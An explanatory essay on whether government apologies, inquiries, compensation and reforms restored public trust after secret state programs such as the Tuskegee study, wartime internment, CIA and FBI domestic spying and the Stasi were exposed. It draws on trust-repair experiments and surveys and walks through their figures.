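# Whether apologies, inquiries and reparations repaired trust after secret state programs were exposed

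## Secret programs, broken trust and what counts as repair

A secret state program is a government activity that officials hide from the people it affects, or justify to them with hidden or false evidence. It is exposed when the public learns of it, whether through a leak, a newspaper, a court case or an admission. Governments have responded to exposure with apologies, inquiries, payments to victims, dismissals and new rules, usually saying they wanted to restore trust. Researchers have good answers for only a few cases about which of these responses worked, among whom, how far and how fast.

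### The main cases

In 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama began recording the course of untreated syphilis. According to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the study involved 600 Black men, 399 of whom had the disease. Researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and never offered them penicillin, which was the treatment of choice by 1943. An Associated Press story exposed the study in 1972.

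During the Second World War the United States removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, from the West Coast and confined them in camps. Officials did this openly and defended it in court as a military necessity. Four decades later a researcher discovered that the War Department had altered the evidence.

U.S. intelligence agencies spied on Americans for decades before the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in 1974 that the CIA had been watching antiwar activists. The Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) documented nearly a quarter of a million letters that the CIA had opened and photographed, more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at FBI headquarters, and millions of private telegrams that the National Security Agency had obtained from three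 telegraph companies.

In communist Europe the secret police recruited citizens to inform on colleagues and neighbours. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988, according to the BStU, the archive that took over its files. After 1989 the region's new governments had to decide whether former informers could hold public office.

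Under apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation and white-minority rule, members of the security forces secretly tortured and killed opponents. The government elected in 1994 created a Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which could grant amnesty to perpetrators who disclosed what they had done.

The Church Committee distinguished internment from the spying it was investigating. The senators wrote that officials had carried out internment under a public order, so the victims knew what was happening to them and could challenge it in court. Gordon Hirabayashi, an American citizen living in Seattle, did so after defying both the curfew and the order to report for removal. In 1943 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his curfew conviction, deferring to what the justices took to be a military judgment that the army could not quickly separate the loyal from the disloyal.

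Six years after the senators drew their contrast, the archival researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found the only surviving copy of the original report by General John DeWitt, who had issued the orders. According to *Hirabayashi v. US* (1987), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals ruling that cleared Hirabayashi, DeWitt had written that nobody could reliably tell loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones. He had not claimed that time was short. War Department officials suggested some fifty-five changes, had him insert a passage stating that "time was of the essence", and tried to destroy the originals.

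The Justice Department's lawyers did not know about DeWitt's first version, but they too concealed evidence. The Solicitor General, who argues the government's side before the Supreme Court, knew of a naval intelligence report that only a small percentage of Japanese Americans posed a potential threat and that the most dangerous were already known or in custody. He did not tell the justices. Neal Katyal acknowledged this in *Confession of Error* in 2011, while he was Acting Solicitor General. Internment was therefore a public policy based on falsified and withheld evidence, and the access to the courts that impressed the Church Committee was worth less than it seemed in 1976.

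Tuskegee is an awkward fit for a different reason. The researchers deceived their subjects but published updates in medical journals, as *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* points out. Any physician could have read about the untreated men. Anyone who learned this in 1972 had grounds to distrust medicine generally, not just the Public Health Service.

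Who answers for the wrong also matters. The FBI and the CIA survived exposure and had to answer for their own actions. East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, and truth commissions usually speak for a new regime about the crimes of an old one. A successor government, which answers for wrongs it did not commit, can condemn them with little damage to itself. It also has no earlier level of trust to restore, so what looks like repair in these countries may be closer to earning trust for the first time.

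### Trust, legitimacy and approval

Trust is the expectation that an institution will act competently and honestly toward you when you cannot check. Political scientists have offered many rival definitions. In *Lustration and Transitional Justice*, a study of how the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland dealt with tainted officials, the political scientist Roman David (2011) favours Ken Newton's definition of political trust as the belief that people in power will not deliberately harm us if they can avoid it and will look after our interests if they can. David thinks this minimal standard suits countries whose rulers deliberately abused their citizens, and it suits Tuskegee for the same reason. The men there could not check what the doctors were giving them or why.

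Legitimacy is the belief that an institution has the right to hold its power, and people can keep that belief while disliking much of what the institution does. This distinction owes much to Easton's *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), which separated specific support, or approval of what the authorities do, from diffuse support, or attachment to an institution for what it is. Easton counted legitimacy as one form of diffuse support. An American who learned in 1975 that the CIA had been opening mail might condemn the program and lose trust in the agency, expecting it to lie about the next one, but still consider it legitimate because she accepts that the country should have a foreign intelligence service under laws that Congress writes.

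How far such damage spreads is uncertain. Soon after Watergate, the scandal that drove President Nixon from office in 1974, Easton asked whether Americans were moving from distrust of particular presidents to distrust of all presidents. A change of president can cure the first kind of distrust.

Surveys often fail to separate these attitudes. Easton quoted a British study by Citrin and Elkins, which concluded that measures of political trust "are strongly colored by evaluations of incumbent authorities". He suspected a similar problem in Murphy and Tanenhaus's work on the Supreme Court. They tried to measure lasting attachment to the Court by asking whether it did its job impartially and competently, but the answers tracked people's policy positions more closely than attachment should. A popular new president can therefore raise the trust figures for every federal agency, including one that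 has done nothing to earn it.

### Whose trust

A response can succeed with the public and fail with the victims, or the reverse, so a single national figure is of little use. The last man in the Tuskegee study died in January 2004 and the last widow receiving benefits died in January 2009, although ten of the participants' children still receive medical and health benefits, according to the CDC. Descendants were parties to the settlement from the beginning. The CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee* lists $15,000 for the heirs of each deceased man in the syphilitic group and $5,000 for the heirs of each deceased man in the comparison group. Surveys about Tuskegee today can reach those descendants, Black Americans with no family tie to the study, or the public at large, but not the men the doctors deceived. These groups may react quite differently to the same apology.

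Another problem is that many victims of secret surveillance do not know they are victims. The Church Committee observed that a person whose marriage or career an agency had covertly damaged might never suspect the cause. In Germany, a law in force from 29 December 1991 opened the Stasi's files, and over three million people have since viewed their own, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi*. Many discovered that someone had informed on them, and under what code name. For them, the exposure that mattered came when they read their files, perhaps years after the Stasi had fallen.

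The general public is also divided. In the countries David studied, a minority still sympathised with the old regime. Firing a former informer might raise trust among the majority but leave it unchanged or lower it among the minority, so a national average could show no effect. David therefore asked respondents whether they condemned the wrongdoer and wanted him punished, and accounted for their answers in the analysis.

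### Three tests of repair

Strictly defined, repair is a rise in trust or legitimacy that would not have happened without a response to the exposure. Three tests of repair are whether trust returns to its earlier level, whether it ends up higher than it would have without the response, and whether people change their behavior as well as their survey answers.

A return to the earlier level of trust, the test of repair most people have in mind, is flawed because the earlier trust may have been misplaced. A man in the Tuskegee study who trusted his doctors in 1950 was wrong to, but a survey that year would have counted his trust as a good result. If an agency regains its old standing without changing its conduct, people are again trusting it when they shouldn't. David repeats the political theorist Russell Hardin's reminder that complete trust is not always good. The CDC made a related point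 in 2022, when it marked fifty years since the study ended with an event meant to help public health leaders "move from trust to trustworthiness".

Gain over what would have happened anyway is the test that matters most for judging an apology or an inquiry, and an invented example shows why. Suppose 60 per cent of people trust an agency. A secret program comes to light and the figure falls to 40. The agency apologises, and two years later the figure stands at 50. The apology seems to have recovered half the loss. But suppose that over the same two years trust in comparable agencies, which had no scandal and made no apology, also rose by 10 points, from 55 to 65. The gain is the agency's own rise minus the rise elsewhere:

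(50 − 40) − (65 − 55) = 0

The agency's score rose from 40 to 50, but this does not show that trust was repaired, because the scores of comparable agencies rose at least as much. If those agencies had stayed at 55, the agency would have gained 10 points relative to them, or 15 points if they had fallen to 50.

The apology may have worked even if the result is zero. Subtracting the change in trust at comparable agencies is reliable only if trust in all the agencies would have moved together without an apology. If the apology made people think better of the whole government, trust in the comparable agencies rose too, and subtracting that rise hides a real effect. The method can also overstate the effect, because trust that has just fallen sharply may recover by itself once the story leaves the news, and the comparable agencies would have no such recovery to subtract.

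The test of changed behaviour exists because people may not act on the trust they express. A man can tell an interviewer that he trusts the health service and still avoid its clinics. Better evidence would be that he sees a doctor or joins a medical study, or in other settings that people report crimes and pay their taxes. But behaviour is ambiguous too, since a patient with only one hospital within reach will use it whatever he thinks of it. Those three million readers of Stasi files trusted the new archive enough to apply to it, but they applied because they were suspicious of the old state, and the number alone doesn't show which feeling was growing. Behaviour is most persuasive as evidence when it changes in line with what people say.

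### Why good evidence is rare

Few cases allow even the simplest of these tests, because few surveys predate exposure. Pollsters do not ask about programs they have never heard of. The Church Committee's investigators uncovered two National Security Agency programs, SHAMROCK and MINARET, that the public had not known about, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. In a police state, a survey would have been of little use anyway, since people had good reason to hide their opinions from pollsters.

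Comparing places can sometimes substitute for the missing survey. The Stasi had more spies in some parts of East Germany than in others, so in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) compared areas on either side of administrative borders. They also used an instrumental variable, a statistical method for isolating differences in spying that did not arise from differences between the places themselves. Denser spying led to persistently lower trust in other people and in institutions after reunification. This is strong evidence that the harm outlasted the East German state, but the study measured only the damage, not whether opening the files or removing informers undid any of it.

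Governments also combine responses, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one on trust. After the Tuskegee story broke, the government stopped the study within months, arranged medical care for the survivors on the advice of a 1973 panel, settled a lawsuit for $10 million in 1974 and extended the care to wives, widows and children in 1975. Congress also passed a law on research ethics during this period. The presidential apology came in 1997. Crediting it with a change in trust would require ruling out the money, the care and the law as causes. The same problem applies to the intelligence scandals. Between 1976 and 1978, the Senate created a permanent committee to oversee the agencies, the Attorney General issued new guidelines, Congress required warrants from a special court for surveillance, and the country elected a different president.

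Governments also choose when to respond. A president is more likely to apologise when the public already supports an apology, or when the guilty officials are dead and apologising carries little political risk. Trust may then rise because of the conditions that led to the apology, rather than the apology itself. Governments choose the form of their response too. When Hirabayashi went back to court in 1983, government lawyers conceded that the circumstances of his convictions may have been unjust, but they asked the judge to end the case without examining the facts. The judge refused and held a full hearing. Had he agreed, Hirabayashi would have got the outcome he wanted, but the court would not have made its public findings about the altered report.

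With so little data, scholars turned to theory. For each way of dealing with tainted officials, David found one body of work that predicted good effects on trust and another, equally plausible, that predicted bad ones. Dismissing informers, for example, might signal a clean break with the old regime or look like one of its purges.

Experiments can separate the effect of one response from the effects of other responses and of timing, because the researcher decides who hears about which response. David had interviewers in three countries tell people a story about a man who had secretly reported on his colleagues under communism. The sixteen versions differed in whether he kept his government job, whether he confessed, and whether the authorities exposed him. Since each respondent heard only one version, a difference in trust between the groups must come from how the story ended and not from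 the year or the party in power. But the experiment was less realistic than a real case, because respondents judged a fictional informer they had never worked with, in the same interview in which they first heard about him.

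## Why lies are harder to repair than mistakes

People can lose trust in an institution because they think it is incompetent or because they think it is dishonest. Psychologists call a failure of skill a competence violation, and a breach of trust that shows bad faith, such as a lie, an integrity violation. The army's claim that it had no time to tell loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones would have been a mistake if officers had believed it, but the rewriting of General DeWitt's report made it a lie. Outsiders often can't tell a lie from a mistake, so an agency caught lying has a reason to claim it was confused.

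### What one lie reveals

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains why the difference between lies and mistakes matters, using a theory from the psychologists Reeder and Brewer. People assume that an honest person never lies, while a dishonest person lies or tells the truth, whichever benefits them. They therefore infer much more about a speaker's honesty from a lie than from a true statement. With skill, they give more weight to a success than to a failure, because they assume that anyone can have a bad day but only a skilled person can do something very difficult.

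Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, can put invented numbers on this. Suppose an observer thinks an official is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. Honest officials tell the truth 99 times in 100. Dishonest ones tell it 80 times in 100, because lying usually isn't worth the trouble. After one true statement, the probability that the official is honest is

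(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.55

After one lie it is

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.05

The true statement raises the observer's confidence from 50 to 55 per cent, and the lie cuts it to 5. After the lie, it would take fourteen true statements in a row to bring it back to almost 50. If skilled analysts solve a hard problem 70 per cent of the time and unskilled ones 5 per cent, one failure lowers the observer's confidence that an analyst is skilled from 50 to 24 per cent, but a single success afterwards raises it to 82.

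The fourteen statements count only if the observer can check them, which is seldom possible with a secret agency. A good record under close supervision also proves little, because a dishonest official who knows that auditors are reading his files will tell the truth about as often as an honest one. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, describe an experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan in which people who had used binding contracts similarly credited the contract, not their partner, for the partner's good behaviour.

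Good intentions only partly protect trust. According to *Prosocial Lies* (2014), well-meant lies raise trust in the liar's kindness but lower trust in their integrity.

### Apology and denial

Kim and colleagues showed 200 students a video of a job interview and asked them to judge the applicant as if they were hiring a senior tax accountant. The recruiter confronted her with a report that she had filed a return understating a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax code, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

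A job candidate accused of ignorance did better to apologise, but if she was accused of cheating, she did better to deny it. Students rated her integrity 4.39 out of 7 when she denied cheating and 2.73 when she apologised, a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. They were also more willing to hire her after a denial, by just over half a standard deviation. On a third measure, willingness to take risks with her, the best reply did not depend on the accusation.

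A pilot study with 71 other students allows a rough estimate of how much trust each reply restored. The accusation of cheating cut her integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14. The apology restored about a fifth of that loss, and the denial about three-quarters. The accusation of ignorance cut her competence rating from 5.64 to 2.68, and either reply restored around 60 per cent of the loss.

Denial worked because the charge was hearsay. In a second experiment with 444 students, Kim and colleagues added a ruling by the state accountancy board that found her guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings out of 7 from the first experiment and from the students in the second who read that the board had found her guilty.

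| Accusation | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Would hire after apology | Would hire after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, unproven | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Cheating, unproven | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Ignorance, proven | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Cheating, proven | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |

The bottom row most resembles an exposed state program, since exposure often comes with documents. Once the board had proved the cheating, denying it no longer protected the applicant's reputation for integrity and made students much less willing to hire her. The students were nearly as willing to hire someone who had confessed to cheating as someone who had confessed to ignorance, although they thought far less of her integrity. They rated a cheat who had lied about it no lower on integrity than one who had confessed. Kim and colleagues call this irrational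 and warn that it rewards false denials. An agency that expects the proof to stay hidden has the same temptation to deny.

Later experiments extended the pattern. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) ran two laboratory studies with participants from two countries and found that declining to comment was a poor reply to either accusation. Someone who stays silent neither contests guilt nor promises to improve. This is a problem for intelligence agencies, which often refuse to confirm or deny anything. *Repairing trust with individuals* found that groups judged offenders more harshly than individuals did, but not when the reply suited the accusation.

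People seem to judge companies in much the same way. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (2017), Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis gave 282 students in Sweden newspaper stories about a fictitious energy company accused of bribing foreign officials. When the evidence was thin, students rated the company's integrity 3.59 out of 7 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. When the story included hidden-camera footage of a bribe, the ratings were 3.16 after a denial and 2.43 after an apology, but denial no longer made students significantly more willing to trust the company. The students considered the footage strong but not conclusive evidence, so the denial kept some credibility.

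Other results point the other way. In an experiment with 368 people, *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* found that an apology helped an organisation because people believed it more than an excuse or a refusal, but also hurt it in another way. *"Oops, I Did It" or "It Wasn't Me"*, a study of employers who had broken promises to staff, found that every response helped except denial, and that full reparation helped most. An employee who never got a promised rise knows it, so the employer gains nothing by denying the broken promise. Denial seems to work only when there is room for doubt, so it is probably the wrong choice for a state agency whose own files are in the newspapers, even if the agency cares only about restoring trust.

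### A lie in a money game

The students who judged the accountant had lost nothing themselves. Schweitzer and colleagues put real money at stake for 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22. In each of seven rounds, a player received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing it tripled it to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. At the end, the researchers paid the player's earnings from one randomly chosen round.

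The researchers had invented the partner and scripted him to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Half the players also received handwritten notes before those first two rounds promising them $12. Returning nothing after promising $12 looks planned, whereas a partner who made no promise may have misunderstood the game or given in to temptation. Before the third round, some players received an apology, some a promise of $9 from then on, some both and some neither.

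Among players who received nothing, the lies mainly held back the recovery of trust rather than deepening the initial fall. The lies worked at first, raising the share who passed in round 2 by an estimated 35 percentage points, but by round 3 the deceived and undeceived players were equally wary. As the partner began to behave well, the deceived players fell behind, trailing by 15 points in round 4, 30 in round 5 and 36 in round 6.

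Schweitzer and colleagues were extrapolating when they concluded that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. They fitted a curve to the rounds they had observed, which projected that about 89 per cent of undeceived players would eventually pass, against 52 per cent of deceived ones. That 37-point gap has a standard error of 17, so it could be much smaller. The estimate of the gap in round 6 is more precise, with a standard error of 7.

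A promise to behave better raised passing in round 3 by 58 points among players who had not been deceived, but by only about 7 among those who had been lied to. It made no lasting difference to either group, because after a few rounds players could see that the partner was behaving better. The apology had no detectable effect at any stage, but the partner said only that he was sorry for taking so much. He did not mention his false notes, explain himself or offer any money back. Schweitzer and colleagues accept that an apology for the deception itself might have worked better.

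### Confessing first

In all these experiments, someone else exposed the offender or the victims found out for themselves. An offender can instead reveal the wrong first, which researchers call "stealing thunder". This does not require an apology or even an expression of regret.

Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, ran six experiments with 1,573 students. The offender was a politician whose team had taken a prohibited donation, or a doctor who had failed to care properly for a patient after surgery. Some students learned of the offence from the offender and others from a third party. Confessing first made him seem more trustworthy, but the pooled correlation was only 0.13, meaning that who broke the news accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The effect on his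 credibility was smaller, at 0.09. Students trusted him somewhat more if he also explained why he was coming forward or how he had discovered the problem.

Both offences were closer to negligence than planned deception. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues expect an offender with worse motives to benefit too, but did not test this. They also collected their ratings in the same sitting, so the experiments cannot show whether the small advantage would last a week, let alone the years a government would need.

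The advantage of disclosing first also depends on circumstances. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that it made no difference for companies with a good reputation but considerably reduced the damage for others. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that it worked when people were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western settings and concluded that its effectiveness may vary between cultures.

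Timing probably matters most. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues report a 2018 finding by Krylova and colleagues that people who confess seem more credible when they were unlikely to be caught. Such a confession is persuasive because an insincere party would have too much to lose by making it. An agency that confesses the day before a newspaper exposes its program gives up almost nothing by doing so.

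The best-known American programs offer little evidence about the effect of voluntary disclosure, because journalists exposed both the Tuskegee study and the CIA's domestic spying. Acting Solicitor General Neal Katyal voluntarily admitted in 2011 that the wartime Solicitor General had misled the Supreme Court over the internment of Japanese Americans, but this was twenty-four years after an appeals court had cleared Gordon Hirabayashi.

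### From strangers to states

A student who loses a few dollars to an invented partner in an experiment suffers far less than a man whose doctors left his syphilis untreated for decades, so the percentages from such experiments do not apply to secret state programs. Lies are probably still harder to repair than mistakes in those cases, because the difference depends on what a lie reveals and not on the size of the stakes.

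Players in the money game saw what the partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their $6, so they kept getting evidence that he had reformed. But someone who stops going to the doctor after hearing about Tuskegee gets no such evidence. Distrust that keeps people away from an institution can last simply because they never see it behave well.

Citizens have usually dealt with their government all their lives, but it is less clear how a long relationship changes the result. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a theory that betrayal does more damage between parties who know each other well, though they also suggest that an apology may count for more there. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which admitting fault restored cooperation better than denial after a short acquaintance, but less well after a longer one.

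The most serious objection to carrying these findings over to states is that an institution can replace the people who lied. A dishonest person takes his character with him wherever he goes, but an agency can hire someone else. How far that helps depends on whose lie the public thinks it was. Take the official whose lie left the observer only 5 per cent confident in his honesty, and suppose the agency dismisses him. If the lie was his own idea, his replacement starts afresh at 50 per cent. If the agency taught or ordered him to lie, the replacement inherits the 5. An observer who considers the two explanations equally likely should arrive at

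0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275

Dismissal has raised confidence from 5 per cent to just over 27, a real gain but well short of a fresh start.

Institutions, rather than rogue officials, seem to have been responsible in several of the American cases. The Tuskegee study ran for forty years, long enough for new staff to take over the deception from those who began it. In the internment case, the War and Justice Departments concealed evidence independently of each other. Replacing officials would not have been enough to reassure anyone who knew those facts. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) proposes that compensation and structural change, when voluntary, restore trust by persuading victims that the cause of the wrong is gone. Kim and colleagues did not test dismissals, new rules or oversight committees, but they recommended that others do so. David tested dismissal directly,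 using a story in which a secret informer either kept or lost his government job.

Even replacing everyone does not fully repair trust, since the distrust caused by the Stasi's spying outlasted the Stasi. Although the new institutions had not done the spying, many former Stasi informers were still people's neighbors.

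## Official apologies and the Tuskegee case

An official apology is a public statement on behalf of a state that admits a wrong, accepts responsibility and expresses remorse. It costs less than any other response to exposure, and because it consists only of words, researchers have studied its wording closely. In *Government apologies for historical injustices*, Blatz, Schumann and Ross (2009) listed the elements an apology should contain if both the wronged minority and the rest of the population are to accept it. They coded real government apologies and found that many, though not all, had most of these elements.

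Five elements of an apology matter for the Tuskegee case: expressing remorse, admitting that the act was unjust, accepting responsibility for it, acknowledging the harm it caused and promising that it will not happen again. Scholars often consider regret and responsibility the essence of an apology, according to Blatz (2008), in *How Members of Majority and Victimized Groups Respond to Government Redress*, and think the other elements help it to seem sincere. A president's apology needs both regret and responsibility, because regret that doesn't say who was at fault is only sympathy, and accepting responsibility without regret is only an admission, which a court might have forced him to make.

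### From exposure to apology

After the Tuskegee story broke in 1972, Charlie Pollard, one of the men in the study, went to see the lawyer Fred Gray. His visit led to a class action that the government settled for $10 million, according to HeraldNet. Living men who had syphilis received $37,500 each and living men from the comparison group received $16,000, according to the CDC. The government also promised the survivors burial services in addition to their medical care. A court clerk's office continued to find and pay relatives for decades, making its last recorded payment in 2008. More than 9,000 relatives received money, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

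The US government did not admit wrongdoing when it settled (Associated Press, 2017). An official advisory panel had called the Tuskegee study "ethically unjustified", but for more than two decades the men received money and medical care without an apology.

Eight of the men were still alive when President Clinton apologised on 16 May 1997. He delivered *Remarks in Apology to African-Americans on the Tuskegee Experiment* (Clinton, 1997) at the White House to five of them, including Pollard. There were precedents, as he had apologised in 1995 for secret radiation experiments and Congress had apologised in 1988 for the internment of Japanese Americans. His speech had all five elements. He said he was sorry, called the study "deeply, profoundly, morally wrong" and attributed it to the United States government. He spoke of lives lost and years of anguish, and said that nothing like it could ever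 be allowed to happen again. He also apologised to Macon County, to doctors wrongly associated with the study, and to all African American citizens, for a study he called clearly racist.

Clinton was not president during the Tuskegee study, but the Public Health Service, which ran it, still existed when he apologized. He called the apology a first step towards rebuilding trust, and complained that few African Americans took part in medical studies or donated organs.

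He made five promises to go with it:

- a planning grant for a bioethics centre and museum at Tuskegee
- a report within 180 days on involving minority communities in research
- training materials in ethics for medical researchers within a year
- fellowships in bioethics from September 1998, especially for minority students
- an extension of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission to October 1999.

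He extended the commission by executive order the same day. The planning grant for the centre was $200,000, and seven years later the government added $10 million, according to the CDC's *The Tuskegee Timeline*. Tuskegee University formally opened the centre in 2006, two years after the last man in the study had died.

### Testing Clinton's words

Fourteen years after the speech, psychologists began testing it on 145 African Americans recruited online and paid 30 to 50 cents each. All of them read a summary of the Tuskegee study that mentioned the settlement and the lifetime health care, and then a few words from Clinton honouring the survivors. One group read nothing else. The other five also read excerpts from his apology. The first of these five saw only his expression of remorse, and each later group saw one more element than the group before. The table gives the average ratings out of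 7.

| What participants read | People | Clinton was remorseful | Justice upheld | Trust in government | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | 25 | 4.38 | 4.20 | 3.50 | 4.14 |
| Remorse | 22 | 5.14 | 4.58 | 3.82 | 4.19 |
| Plus admission of injustice | 26 | 5.23 | 4.90 | 4.14 | 4.32 |
| Plus responsibility | 25 | 5.80 | 4.93 | 3.60 | 4.00 |
| Plus acknowledgment of harm | 23 | 5.98 | 5.62 | 4.25 | 4.49 |
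| Plus promise not to repeat | 24 | 5.69 | 5.25 | 3.97 | 4.48 |

Every version of the apology made Clinton's response seem more remorseful than no apology did. Every version except bare remorse also made participants more likely to think that he had affirmed norms of justice, meaning shared standards of how a government should treat people. Apologies with more elements tended to do better on both measures. The effects were large, with the full apology raising the justice rating by almost one standard deviation compared with no apology.

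Trust in the government did not differ significantly between the versions (F(5, 136) = 1.26, p = .285). If the wording had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large more than a quarter of the time. Forgiveness also differed little between the versions (p = .721).

The apology may still have affected trust. With only about 25 people per version, a comparison of two versions had about a 40 per cent chance of detecting a moderate effect (half a standard deviation). Combining the five groups who read an apology gives a better estimate. Their average trust rating was 3.96, compared with 3.50 for those who read none. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this 0.46-point difference runs from about −0.1 to 1.0, so the data are consistent with no effect or with an increase of a whole point.

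Small group sizes are a less likely explanation for another result, which draws on nearly everyone in the experiment. People who found Clinton more remorseful were much more likely to think that he had upheld justice (a correlation of 0.51), but hardly any more likely to trust the government (0.07). The difference probably comes from the questions. The justice questions were about Clinton's response, for example whether it had helped the government see that its past practices were wrong. The trust questions were about whether politicians would act fairly and whether the government would keep to ethical standards in future research, so a participant could believe Clinton was sincere and still doubt his successors.

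The promise that it would never happen again did not visibly raise trust, though it is the element of the apology most directly about the future. Average trust was 3.97 with the promise and 4.25 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. In Schweitzer and colleagues' money game, a promise to behave better also did little to restore trust among players whose partner had already lied to them.

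The experiment had other weaknesses. The apologies with more elements were also longer, so length alone may have impressed people. Some participants, including some in the group that read no apology, must already have known that Clinton had apologised, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

### Willingness to join medical research

Clinton hoped that more African Americans would take part in research. For *Awareness of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study and the US Presidential Apology*, Katz, Kegeles and colleagues (2008) asked 1,133 adults about their willingness to take part. They did the interviews two to three years after the apology, between March 1999 and November 2000 according to KFF Health News' *Blacks Willing To Participate in Medical Research Despite Awareness of Tuskegee Study*. Black respondents had 2.3 times the odds of white respondents of being willing to take part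 in research despite having heard of the apology (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 3.9).

That figure is easy to misread as the effect of the apology. An odds ratio compares the odds of something in two groups, and the groups here were Black and white respondents, not people who had and hadn't heard Clinton apologise. Mays, Coles and Cochran (2012), in *Is There a Legacy of the U.S. Public Health Syphilis Study*, give percentages from the same survey. Forty-one per cent of African Americans and 62 per cent of whites said that knowing about the apology made them less likely to join a study. That leaves 59 per cent and 38 per cent whom it did not put off, and the ratio of the odds is

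(59 / 41) / (38 / 62) = 2.3

The published figure also adjusts for other differences between the groups, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation shows that the ratio means the apology put off a smaller share of Black respondents than of white ones. The ratio would be about the same if the apology had put off only 10 per cent of Black respondents and 20 per cent of white ones, a far better result for Clinton.

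The psychologists who tested Clinton's words cited this survey as evidence that the apology had made Black Americans who knew about the Tuskegee study more trusting of medical research. The survey does not show that, and its percentages suggest the opposite.

The percentages don't prove that the apology backfired either. Katz and colleagues relied on people to know why they felt as they did. Half of the African Americans who had heard of the Tuskegee study said it had made them less likely to take part in research, as did 70 per cent of the whites. Yet a later survey of more than 1,000 people, which Mays and colleagues also describe, found no appreciable relationship between African Americans' awareness of the study and their willingness to take part. If Tuskegee had put off half of those who knew about it, they should have been less willing than those who didn't know. Some people who blamed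 Tuskegee or the apology for their reluctance may have been reluctant anyway.

An apology can still do harm by telling people about a wrong they had never heard of. Mays and colleagues suspect that Clinton's apology affected willingness to join research in this way. In their own survey of low-income neighbourhoods in Los Angeles, 72 per cent of African American respondents had never heard of the Tuskegee study. Of those who had, 29 per cent falsely believed that scientists had injected the men with syphilis. An accurate apology might have been a relief to them. For people who had never heard of the study, the apology was the first news of it, twenty-five years after it was exposed. Katz and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the stronger reaction among whites, who may have found the news more shocking because it clashed with what they expected of their government.

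Participation in research may have been the wrong measure of whether the apology repaired trust. Wendler and colleagues found few differences by race in consent rates among more than 70,000 people invited to take part in research. This casts doubt on the common assumption that Black Americans avoid research because of Tuskegee, which *The legacy of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (Katz, Green and colleagues, 2008) examined. If Black patients consent about as often as white patients, there is little refusal for an apology to overcome, and the low participation that worried Clinton may depend more on whom researchers invite.

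Distrust was nonetheless widespread. Mays and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which 79 per cent of African Americans and 52 per cent of whites thought that someone like them might be used as a guinea pig without consent. People can distrust doctors deeply and still agree to join a study when a particular doctor asks.

### Before and after Canada's apologies

Mays and colleagues knew of only one study of the effects of Clinton's apology, and it had no survey from before the speech. Canadian researchers did survey people before a government apology. On 22 June 2006 Prime Minister Stephen Harper apologised for the head tax, a charge equal to about two years' wages that Canada had once imposed only on Chinese immigrants. Each surviving payer, or the widow or widower of one who had died, received $20,000. The tax was never secret, so this case shows how people respond to a government's remorse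 but not how they respond when the government also deceived them.

Blatz, Day and Schryer, in *Official Public Apology Effects on Victim Group Members' Evaluations*, surveyed Canadian students in May 2006 and again about four weeks after the apology. The second time, the students read its full text before answering. Only 58 Chinese Canadians and 59 others completed both surveys. On a scale of 1 to 7, the Chinese Canadians' feelings towards Canadians of European descent rose from 4.48 to 4.72. But the other students' feelings towards the same group rose from 5.00 to 5.19, so the gain among Chinese Canadians over and above everyone else's was

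(4.72 − 4.48) − (5.19 − 5.00) = 0.05

The subtraction may hide part of the effect, since the other students read the apology too. Even without the subtraction, the average rise for all the students was small and not statistically significant (p = .07). Chinese Canadians felt no more attached to Canada than before. They quite liked the apology, rating it 4.85 out of 7, but gave only 3.19 to a set of statements that included the claim that it would prevent similar injustices. As in the Tuskegee experiment, people accepted the apology but didn't expect it to change much.

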